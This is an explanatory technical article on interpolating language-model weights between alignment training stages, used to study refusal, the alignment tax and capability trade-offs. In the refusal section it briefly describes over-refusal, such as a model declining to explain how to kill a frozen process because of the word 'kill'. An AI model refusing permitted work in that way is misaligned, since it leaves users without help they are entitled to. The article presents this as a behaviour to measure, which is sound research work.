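# Weight interpolation between alignment training stages as a diagnostic of model behaviour

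## What an interpolation sweep is and what it is meant to show

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on several billion stored numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights but not the program. Developers train in stages, and some publish a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) after each stage, so outsiders can compare the model before and after a stage. Weight interpolation mixes the two checkpoints. For example, adding 70% of each weight in the earlier checkpoint to 30% of the matching weight in the later one produces a new model that runs like any other. An interpolation sweep runs the same tests on a series of such mixtures, from the pure earlier model to the pure later one.

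Interpolation sweeps are of interest mostly for studying alignment training, the stages meant to make a model useful and make it decline harmful requests. This training changes many behaviours at once. A sweep gives a curve for each test instead of only the two scores from before and after training. The idea is to read this curve like a drug's dose-response curve, though it is an open question how far that reading is valid.

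### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably follow instructions. The classic recipe for the later stages comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate example answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked rival outputs for 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model on 31,000 prompts so that its answers scored well with the reward model. The last two steps together are called reinforcement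 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Many developers now train models on the same preferences more cheaply with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method at length. Developers still use reinforcement learning, but in a different role. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker replaces human preferences, and the model earns a reward when its code passes the tests or its arithmetic is correct.

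In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word pieces), continued training on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, extended the models to long documents, and then applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. They released the intermediate checkpoints, so a sweep can be run across any single stage. The stages and their order vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows Apertus 1.5 8B through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, and one branch of Olmo 3 goes from the base model directly to reinforcement learning. "Before alignment" can therefore mean several different checkpoints, so a sweep is hard to interpret unless both of its endpoints are named.

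### Mixing two sets of weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treat all of a model's weights as one long list, a vector θ with as many entries as the model has weights. Two models of the same architecture have lists of the same length, with matching entries in matching places, so one can subtract them entry by entry. The later list minus the earlier one is the update vector, which records everything the stage did to the weights. A mixture with coefficient λ is then

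θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_before + λ θ_after

which is the same as starting from θ_before and adding λ times the update vector. At λ = 0 this gives the earlier model back, and at λ = 1 the later one.

A toy model with two weights shows that behaviour can change nonlinearly even when the weights move in a straight line. The model multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. Training changes the weights from (1, 3) to (3, 1), so the update vector is (2, −2). For an input of 1, the models before and after training both output 3, so comparing only these two would suggest that training changed nothing. Adding a quarter of the update (λ = 0.25) gives weights of (1.5, 2.5) and an output of 3.75, and adding half (λ = 0.5) gives weights of (2, 2) and an output of 4.

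The mixture at λ = 0.5 differs from the model halfway through training, because training follows a winding path through weight space while the sweep follows a straight line. If one behaviour appears at a lower λ than another, that order describes only the mixtures, and the model may well have learned the two in the opposite order.

Averaging of this kind came from work on image classifiers, under names such as WiSE-FT and model soups. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied it to a language model before and after RLHF. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, swept between base and instruct models of the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families, mostly along a slightly curved path, with the straight line as a check. Making the mixtures took no further training and did not require a graphics processor. (Testing them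 is another matter.)

### The alignment tax and refusal

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the cost of insisting on alignment where it conflicts with competence. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page defines the term more broadly, as any additional cost of making an AI aligned, and its reading list includes a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky on extra development time. According to the Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* page, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, and alignment is functionally impossible if the tax is at its maximum.

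Once researchers began measuring the alignment tax, the term soon came to mean only lost test performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put fourteen example conversations before each task to prompt helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Their small models wrote worse code with this preamble, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, a test of common sense and translation from French. They worried that such a tax gives people a reason to prefer unaligned but more capable models.

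Papers use the term "alignment tax" for losses measured from different starting models. The InstructGPT comparison used GPT-3, a base model, as its baseline. Lin and colleagues measured from the instruction-tuned model just before RLHF, and the survey by Xiao and colleagues also uses the SFT model as the baseline. If SFT caused the entire loss, the same final model would show a large tax relative to the base model and none relative to the SFT model. In a sweep, the tax is always relative to the model at λ = 0.

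The size of the alignment tax also depends on the metric. Hu and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, as a base model and 39.8% as an instruct model. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.02 to 0.53. Someone who looked only at accuracy would report a tax of 2.6 points and miss that the model had become highly overconfident.

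Refusal is the behaviour that alignment training most visibly adds. Askell and colleagues specify that an assistant should politely refuse to help build a bomb, and they expected harmlessness to conflict with helpfulness at times. Over-refusal is a bad resolution of that conflict. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the request contains the word "kill". The refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the rate on harmless ones, since a model that declines everything scores 100% on both.

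Neither end of a sweep has a guaranteed refusal rate. InstructGPT still followed most instructions that could lead to harm after alignment training. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of equal size. The fourteen conversations in the 2021 experiments contained no refusals, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

### When λ counts as a dose

A dose-response test in pharmacology gives different groups different amounts of one substance and records the same outcome, the response, in each. A common description of the resulting S-shaped curve is the Hill equation:

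R(D) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) · Dⁿ / (Dⁿ + D₅₀ⁿ)

R₀ is the response without the drug, and R_max is the most the drug can produce. D₅₀, the half-maximal dose, is the dose at which the response is halfway between the two. The exponent n sets the slope. Going from 10% to 90% of the full effect takes an 81-fold increase in dose when n = 1 but only a threefold increase when n = 4, where the drug behaves almost like a switch. Another group, the placebo arm, receives an inert preparation that looks the same, so that the experimenter can subtract the effect of the act of treatment itself.

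When a response is all-or-nothing, a dose-response curve shows the share of subjects who respond. Refusal is also all-or-nothing, so the curve for a sweep shows the share of requests the model refuses at each λ. The counterpart of the half-maximal dose is the switch point, the λ at which half of the responses show the new behaviour. If the later model declines 40% of harmful requests and no mixture declines more, there is a half-maximal λ but no switch point, because the refusal rate never reaches 50%.

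The analogy to a drug trial is inexact at both ends of the sweep. A trial can usually raise the dose until the response levels off, whereas λ = 1 is just where the developer stopped training. And λ = 0 is not always an untreated baseline. For example, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training.

The curve also doesn't have to be S-shaped. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) varies the strength of a signal added to a model's internal activity while it runs, instead of interpolating weights. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily with strength until the output collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths and settled into a new pattern at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, more strength only suppressed the model's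 usual tendency to ask the user, and no new behaviour replaced it.

λ can be treated as a dose only if the weights alone change along the sweep. The architecture, prompt and sampling settings must stay fixed. Keeping the prompt fixed is awkward because base and instruct models usually expect different prompt formats, but a tester who switches format partway through changes the prompt as well as the weights.

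The mixtures must also still function. The toy weights (1, 3) and (−1, −3) both have a product of 3, but their average, (0, 0), has a product of 0. Real models can fail in a similar way. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics changes smoothly between a small instruct model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and versions of it with further SFT on mathematics. It also reports that mixtures of the Qwen2.5 base models and their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, which had far more additional training, did worse than both endpoints at all three model sizes. A drop in the middle of such a sweep reflects damage from mixing the weights, so each pair of models needs to be checked for it.

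The model's response needs to be measured the same way at every point in the sweep. On one word-prediction test, Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed the score much more than the alignment preamble did. A formatting change of that kind can hide an effect of ordinary size.

The last control is a placebo, an equally large but irrelevant change to the weights, which should not produce the effect. Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran this control on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting update vector from the original model, which is a sweep in the negative direction. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, but stayed at 4.8% with a random vector of the same magnitude. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted the strongest 1% of directions in selected weight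 matrices and compared the damage with the average damage from five matched random edits. The targeted edit did more harm in all 20 combinations of model and reasoning test, and the difference was statistically significant in 18.

A placebo, here a random vector of the same size as the update, can also help show whether side effects are specific to the update. In the largest of the image models that Ilharco and colleagues edited, subtracting an update vector cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while the random vector cut it only to 60.9%. Accuracy on an unrelated control task fell from 75.5% to 72.9% with either vector. The drop on the target tasks was therefore specific to the update, while the drop on the control task was about what any change of that size would have caused. Part of an apparent alignment tax partway along a sweep could have the same cause, and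 a placebo is needed to check.

### What the two endpoints leave out

Suppose the conditions hold. The gain over a plain before-and-after comparison is easiest to see in *SLIM* (2026), which combines models in fixed proportions and then turns the strength of the whole combination up. This is a neighbouring technique, and its scale is not λ, but the logic carries over. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

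| Scale | Instruction following | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61.0 | 71.6 | 84.1 |
| 1.5 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 91.9 |
| 2.0 | 58.4 | 49.4 | 94.7 |
| 2.5 | 49.5 | 37.1 | 97.2 |
| 3.0 | 47.3 | 31.5 | 98.1 |
| 3.5 | 41.4 | 19.1 | 97.8 |

Between the first and last rows, safety rises by 13.7 points and mathematics falls by 52.5. The second row already has more than half of the safety gain with about an eighth of the mathematics loss, and instruction following has improved. The endpoints alone would make the trade-off look much worse than it is at the second row, and they would not show that safety changes early here while mathematics declines later. On a Llama model, the coding score collapsed to 0.4 or less once the scale reached 2, and two endpoints could not have shown where that drop occurred.

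Testing only the endpoints also doesn't show whether behaviours change together. If the later model refuses both bomb-making questions and harmless chemistry questions, it may have learned both refusals as a single habit. But there may be a range of λ in which the interpolated model refuses the bomb-making questions and answers the chemistry ones, which would mean the over-refusal is separable, at least in the weights.

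If λ can be treated as a dose of alignment training, a sweep should show how much capability is lost to alignment and how early the loss occurs. It should also show the threshold at which refusal begins and whether over-refusal begins there too. A third use is to compare training methods, such as DPO and RLVR, by their whole curves instead of their final scores. This use looks the most fragile, because λ = 0.5 means half of a different update vector for each method, and one vector may be far longer than the other.

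## Why a mixture of two models' weights can work

Training adjusts a network's weights to work together, so averaging them with the weights of an unrelated network usually ruins the result. Averaging a model's weights with those of its fine-tuned version often doesn't, partly because both sets of weights are organised in the same way and partly because fine-tuning has not moved them far.

### Why unrelated networks do not average

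The hidden neurons in a layer have no fixed order. If two of them trade places, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the network computes exactly the same function, but its weights are in different positions. Suppose one network detects fur with its first neuron and wheels with its second, while another does the reverse. Averaging their weights gives two identical neurons that each respond a little to fur and a little to wheels, so the later layers can no longer distinguish a cat from a car. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that even a trained network and a reordered copy of itself tend to have a range of mixtures between them that perform poorly.

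Rescaling causes a similar problem. In many networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, because of this, the loss on the straight line between two equally good solutions can rise without limit. For example, the two-weight model from the previous section multiplies its input by both weights. With weights of (10, 0.1) or (0.1, 10), it outputs 1 for an input of 1, but with their average, (5.05, 5.05), it outputs about 25.5. If the weights are 100 and 0.01 instead, the averaged model outputs about 2,500.

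Researchers can undo some of this by matching the neurons of two networks before averaging them. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) did so for pairs of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, but the mixtures remained poor at both the standard width and twice that width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening the networks steadily improves their mixtures without any matching. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies more general matching methods to independently trained image and language models. A sweep between training stages needs no matching, because the later model starts with the earlier one's neurons, in the same order and at the same scale.

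### Loss barriers and shared training

The usual measure of damage from mixing is the loss barrier. If L(λ) is the loss of the mixture at λ (the error measure that training tries to reduce), the barrier is

B = max over λ of L(λ) − ½ [L(0) + L(1)]

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) call two networks linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero (a "mode" here is a low-loss solution). They measured classification error instead of loss, at 30 values of λ, and in practice counted networks as connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

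Their experiment measured how much training two networks need to share for a mixture of their weights to work. They trained two copies of a network on the same images in different random orders. When they made the copies before any training, so that both started from the same random weights, mixtures of the finished networks did no better than guessing, except for one small network that reads handwritten digits. When they trained the network for a while before copying it, sharing the first 3% of training was enough to remove the barrier for ResNet-20, while ResNet-50, a larger network with a harder task, needed about 20%. In the two architectures they checked, the result was the same when each copy trained for the full length after the split, so less time apart doesn't explain it.

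Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Two image models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained model had no barrier between them, while two models trained from scratch did, even when they began with the same random weights. On a set of photographs, the fine-tuned pair ended 193 units apart in weight space, and the pair trained from scratch ended 815 apart. A fine-tuned model was 165 units from its pretrained start, which is the distance a sweep between stages would cross. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaves the weights in a broad basin of low loss and that fine-tuning moves them within it. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), gives a theoretical bound on the damage from mixing, which tightens as the distance shrinks.

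Long training can still move a model too far for mixing to work. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the barrier between fine-tuned language models grows the longer they are fine-tuned, though it stayed below 0.35 at five times the optimal length. Those models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits the update to a few directions in each weight matrix, and the paper attributes their staying in the basin to this restriction. Post-training often changes all the weights without such a limit, which may partly explain why mixtures of Qwen2.5 and its heavily retrained Coder versions failed in *Task Vector Descent*, despite their common ancestry.

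The barrier formula suits endpoints with roughly equal loss, which a model before and after an alignment stage may not have. Suppose the loss rises in a straight line from 2 at λ = 0 to 4 at λ = 1. The maximum is 4 and the average of the endpoints is 3, so the formula gives a barrier of 1 even though mixing has done no harm. If the loss instead jumps to 3.5 at λ = 0.25, the formula still gives 1. The version in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* subtracts the height of the straight line at each λ, (1 − λ)L(0) + λL(1), instead of the average. It gives 0 in the first case and at least 1 in the second, so it is the better choice for a sweep between stages. Neither version is much evidence of how training went, and *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) casts doubt on inferring much from the shape of such a path.

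### WiSE-FT, a sweep on an image model

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) interpolated between the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, as a sweep between alignment stages does. They called the method WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). Their model was CLIP, which had learned from pictures and captions on the web. CLIP can classify photographs without training on that task (zero-shot) by comparing each photograph with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", so the pretrained model at λ = 0 was already a working classifier.

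The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and mixed the two models in varying proportions. They tested the mixtures on ImageNet and on five related collections with a shifted distribution, meaning that the images differ systematically from the training images. One consists of sketches, for example, and another of renditions such as sculptures. The percentages of correct labels were:

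| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (λ = 0) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Mixture at λ = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Mixture at the best λ for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuned (λ = 1) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on the shifted sets, a drop much like an alignment tax. The equal mixture was more accurate than either model on ImageNet and on each of the five shifted sets, so accuracy on all six peaked somewhere between the two models. Accuracy varied most on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. It was 77.7% before fine-tuning, 65.4% after it and 79.9% for the mixture.

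A useful baseline for such curves is to pick one of the two models at random for each input, using the fine-tuned model with probability λ and the zero-shot model otherwise. The expected accuracy then lies on the straight line between the two models' accuracies. Wortsman and colleagues found that the weight mixtures matched or beat this line at every λ on all six sets.

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, there is a short proof of what the mixture computes. CLIP turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), and a linear classifier W turns that list into one score per label. If g stays fixed and fine-tuning changes W₀ into W₁, the scores of the mixture are

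g(x)ᵀ[(1 − λ)W₀ + λW₁] = (1 − λ) g(x)ᵀW₀ + λ g(x)ᵀW₁

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two models' scores, so mixing the weights gives exactly the same result as running both models and averaging their outputs. Averaging outputs is called ensembling, and it often does better than either model alone when the two make different mistakes.

Averaging scores also lets the more confident model win. Suppose the zero-shot model prefers "cat" to "dog" by 2 points and the fine-tuned model prefers "dog" by 6. The mixture's preference for "dog" is 8λ − 2, which passes zero at λ = 0.25. The score moves in a straight line, but the label flips at a single point. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned classifier was the more confident of the two on ImageNet and the zero-shot model on the shifted images, so each tended to prevail where it was more accurate. (For language models,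 Lin and colleagues give a related explanation in terms of features that the two models share.)

The proof fails once fine-tuning changes the earlier layers too, because the mixture's output is then no longer an average of two outputs. Even so, at λ = 0.5, full fine-tuning scored higher on the shifted sets, with 76.9% against 75.9% when only the classifier had changed. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) later tested WiSE-FT with only thousands of training images. With CLIP, it still improved robustness on wildlife photographs and tissue scans, where other methods often failed.

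### Siblings and successive stages

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the weights of models fine-tuned separately from the same starting point. They first fine-tuned a CLIP model 72 times with different training settings. The best single version scored 80.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% on the shifted sets, while the average of all 72 scored 80.0% and 51.5%. They also built a "greedy soup", adding a model to the average only if accuracy on held-out images didn't fall. It used five of the versions and scored 81.0% and 50.8%. With 58 versions of a larger model, ViT-G, the greedy soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%.

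Averaging sometimes failed even when the models shared a starting point. The same researchers fine-tuned five text models on four classification tasks, with 32 versions of each and a very wide range of learning rates (the size of each training step). The plain average never beat the best single version. For BERT-large, a language model from 2018, the best version scored 88.8 on recognising paraphrases, while the average scored 15.8. In the image experiments, barriers appeared mainly between models trained with high learning rates.

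Mixing siblings answers a different question from mixing successive stages. Call the shared start θ_start, and suppose the two siblings' updates consist of a common part s and individual parts a and b. A mixture of the siblings is then

θ_start + s + (1 − λ)a + λb

A sweep between two siblings replaces the weight changes specific to one with those specific to the other, while the changes they share stay at full strength at every λ. If both siblings learned to refuse harmful requests through the same changes, the sweep leaves those changes intact. A sweep between successive stages uses the mixture θ_start + λδ, where δ is the whole update vector, so all of the stage's changes shrink together as λ falls. Only this second kind of sweep includes the model from before the stage's training, at λ = 0.

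Models trained from the same starting point on different rewards can be mixed. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) took an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B language model and trained two copies separately with reinforcement learning to summarise news. One copy's reward model favoured completeness and the other's favoured factual accuracy. As λ went from 0 to 1, the mixtures traded one quality for the other, and their scores lay above the straight line between the endpoints. Training a new model for every balance of the two rewards took much more computation and gave slightly better trade-offs on news but slightly worse ones on Reddit posts. Mixing still worked when training lasted twice as long.

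Models trained on conflicting rewards are harder to combine. Rame and colleagues got worse results for an image generator when they included an "nsfw" reward that was inversely correlated with image quality. They suggest that opposed rewards push the weights further apart. Sibling models trained separately on helpfulness and harmlessness may also be hard to combine, because those goals can conflict.

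### When behaviour should follow a straight line

In one of Rame and colleagues' experiments, on image captions, one reward changed in a straight line with λ and another along a parabola. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope and curvature at one point, explains why both can happen. Let f(λ) be one of a model's raw scores for a fixed input, such as the score for beginning an answer with "Sorry". Let g be the gradient of that score at the earlier model, which gives the effect of a small change to each weight. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to the weights. Then

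f(λ) ≈ f(0) + λ g·δ + ½ λ² δᵀHδ

The first two terms describe a straight line, and the third adds curvature. In the toy model with weights (1, 3) and update vector (2, −2), the gradient is (3, 1), so g·δ = 4, and δᵀHδ = −8. This gives f(λ) = 3 + 4λ − 4λ², which matches the earlier outputs of 3.75 at λ = 0.25 and 4 at λ = 0.5.

The curvature in the toy example comes from two weights that multiply each other, so changing both has an effect that changing either alone does not. If training had changed only one of them, the curvature term would vanish and the output would follow a straight line. The linear-classifier result for WiSE-FT holds for the same reason in a large model. Alignment training that changes many layers will produce many such interactions, and the output will stay close to a straight line only if they are small or cancel out.

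Measured against the straight line between the two endpoints, the deviation is approximately

f(λ) − [(1 − λ) f(0) + λ f(1)] ≈ −½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀHδ

It is zero at both ends and largest in magnitude at λ = 0.5, where it equals −δᵀHδ/8. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues derive an exact version that replaces the curvature at a single point with a weighted average of the curvature along the line.

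The approximation is less accurate for large updates. Doubling the length of the update vector doubles the straight-line term, quadruples the curvature term, and multiplies the next term, which the formula leaves out, by eight. Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for the difference in loss between mixing weights and averaging outputs, and tested it on 21 pairs of CLIP models at 11 values of λ. Some pairs consisted of a fine-tuned model and its starting point. The predictions tracked the measured differences well once the researchers excluded the highest learning rate, which had moved the weights furthest.

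Even without curvature, a measured response may not follow a straight line. Converting the cat-and-dog scores above into probabilities in the usual way gives "dog" a probability of 12% at λ = 0, 50% at 0.25, 88% at 0.5 and nearly 100% at 1. These values follow the upper part of an S-curve, although the scores change at a constant rate. An S-shaped refusal curve therefore does not prove that there is a threshold in the weights.

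The same mathematics gives a default expectation for trade-offs. Rame and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which each endpoint is the best possible model for its own objective, and performance falls with the square of the distance from that endpoint. For two successive stages, the damage to the earlier objective then grows as λ², while the remaining shortfall on the later one shrinks as (1 − λ)². At λ = 0.5, the mixture has 75% of the later stage's improvement and only 25% of its damage. Simple geometry thus predicts a favourable trade-off near the middle of a sweep, without assuming any special property of alignment training. Real stages fit the assumption only loosely, since a base model is not the best possible model for mathematics and developers may stop reinforcement learning while the reward is still rising.

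If the loss is bowl-shaped along the line between two models, no mixture's loss can lie above the straight line between the endpoints' losses, but the lowest loss may still be at one end. For a mixture to beat both endpoints and produce an interior peak, the loss must also fall at first as λ moves inward from either end. Small peaks of this kind occur even between unrelated networks. In wide image classifiers with matched neurons, Kiss and colleagues found an average gain of 0.18 percentage points from mixing in 10% of the other network. A step of equal size in a random direction gained nothing, so the direction towards another trained network mattered. Even so, a gain that small in a sweep could have little to do with alignment.

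### Smoothness in language models

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, tested many closely spaced mixtures of fine-tuned language models and found that the output changed predictably throughout. An earlier version of the study, *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024), used Llama 2 7B. For each of five style attributes, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of the model towards opposite extremes, such as polite and impolite. Each mixture generated three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts, and a separate classifier scored the text.

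All five scores rose smoothly with λ. Politeness, formality and simplicity followed roughly straight lines, while sentiment and humour levelled off near one or both ends. The classifier reported probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1, so some of that levelling may come from the measure rather than the writing. The mixtures also remained fluent. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, was between the endpoints' values or lower than both. Beyond the endpoints, the trends continued for many attributes until λ reached about −1 or 2, after which perplexity rose sharply and the scores became erratic.

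Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also mixed models for all five attributes at once. Changing one attribute mostly left the others unchanged, and most of the updates were close to perpendicular to one another, though those for politeness and humour overlapped more. This is encouraging evidence that a sweep can separate behaviours, but the conditions were favourable. LoRA restricted the updates, and the researchers trained each attribute separately, whereas an alignment stage changes many behaviours in a single update. The attributes were also matters of style, which can vary by degrees, unlike refusal.

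## Setting up the sweep

### Endpoints

A sweep from a base model to the finished instruct model covers every stage of post-training. If refusals appear at λ = 0.4, you can't tell from the curve whether SFT or preference training produced them. A sweep from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint contains only the DPO update, so it suits questions about that stage. The wider sweep is still the right choice for measuring the total performance lost to alignment training.

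The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Olmo models, publishes scores after each stage. These are from Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the chat score by 27.5 points, and RLVR then lowered it by 9.9. A sweep from the SFT model to the final model would start at 42.2 and end at 59.8. The DPO checkpoint would almost certainly lie off the straight line between those two models. The safety score was highest after SFT, so a sweep from this model's SFT checkpoint to its DPO checkpoint starts with the safety behaviour already in place.

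Few developers publish enough checkpoints to isolate a training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found ten models with every post-training stage public: OLMo 2 in four sizes, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Tülu 2 in two sizes, Tülu 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. The base models behind the three Tülu models require permission to download, so the researchers started those at SFT. They measured how far each model matches its user's variety of English, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B went from 0.171 as a base model to 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR. SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the drop, which comparing only the base and final models would not have shown.

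Ai2's newest releases under these names serve other purposes. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) presents five small base models with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which suit sweeps within pretraining. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 1, 2026) presents a research agent trained in simulated search environments.

A sweep's two endpoints can also come from the same stage. In a December 2025 update to its Olmo 3 announcement, Ai2 reported resuming the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think 32B for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. A sweep between these two models isolates the extra training. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints saved partway through post-training stages, so one can compare the mixture at λ = 0.5 with a checkpoint saved halfway through the stage. Both endpoints should belong to the same branch, since Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models each have their own SFT and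 DPO checkpoints.

### The path between them

The straight line is the simplest path. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), the curved path that Hu and colleagues mostly used, follows an arc instead. If Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights, the mixture is

θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) θ_before + sin(λΩ) θ_after] / sin Ω

Merging software usually applies SLERP to each weight matrix separately. Following the arc instead of the straight line matters when the angle between the weights is large. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the straight line gives a vector 29% shorter than either, while SLERP keeps the length constant. The angle between successive checkpoints is usually much smaller. An update 5% as long as the weights turns them by at most about 3°, and the midpoint of the straight line is then only about 0.03% too short. For an update this small, the two paths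 should give nearly the same curve, so a clear disagreement suggests a large update or a software error.

DARE-TIES combines two methods for merging several fine-tuned models. DARE deletes a random share p of the entries in each update vector and divides the rest by 1 − p, which leaves the expected update unchanged. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) describes the three steps of TIES in detail. TIES keeps only the largest entries of each update (the top 10% in the paper's tests), takes a vote among the updates on whether each weight should rise or fall, and averages the entries that agree with the result. DARE-TIES replaces the first step with DARE's random deletion.

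A sweep between two stages has only one update vector, so the vote is always unanimous and DARE-TIES reduces to random deletion:

θ(λ) = θ_before + λ (m ∘ δ) / (1 − p)

Here δ is the update vector, and m is a random list of ones and zeros that marks which entries are kept. At λ = 1, the result differs from the later model by random noise with a typical length of √(p/(1 − p)) times that of the update, so the noise is as long as the update at p = 0.5 and three times as long at p = 0.9. Each random draw of m also gives a slightly different curve.

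The straight line is the better default for a diagnostic, because it reaches both endpoints exactly and adds no noise. Some evidence suggests that the more elaborate methods don't make better models either. Hitit and colleagues merged up to twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four language models using six methods, and only plain addition of update vectors reliably improved on the originals. They scaled the combined update by 1.0 for plain addition and by 0.1 for TIES, so the same coefficient can change a model by very different amounts under different methods. Hu and colleagues' comparison on Gemma, in the next section, is closer to a sweep between stages.

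### Keeping everything else fixed

A chat template is the text that software wraps around a request to mark who is speaking. It can affect a model's behaviour more than the training does. For informal English, Kou and colleagues report a matching score of 0.413 for the base OLMo 2 7B with the chat template, but 0.023 for the same model in their comparison across models, which presumably used a different prompt format. Switching formats partway through a sweep could produce a jump of that size without any change in the weights.

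Studies differ in how they use chat templates. Hitit and colleagues used none for any model. *SLIM* used raw prompts for its mixtures on most tests and a shared chat format on the safety tests. Either approach is valid if it stays the same at every λ, but running the whole sweep both with and without the template is safer. If refusal begins at λ = 0.3 with the template and at 0.6 without it, the switch point depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

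The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also has to stay the same. *SLIM* uses the base model's tokenizer and configuration for every mixture and for the unmixed endpoints, so the endpoints' scores can differ from those they get with their own settings. Each token has its own row of weights, so if post-training added tokens, the earlier model needs matching rows before it can be subtracted from the later one. Those rows are untrained at λ = 0 and become more useful as λ rises. At low λ, a model may fail to recognise the marker that ends a turn and keep writing until it reaches the length limit. A grader may then misjudge an otherwise good answer.

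Some templates insert a default system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) when the user supplies none, so it helps to check the exact text that reaches the model. The decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, and the maximum answer length should also stay constant. Always picking the most likely token gives one answer per prompt, and a small shift in probability can completely reverse that answer. Sampling several answers per prompt shows the shift more gradually.

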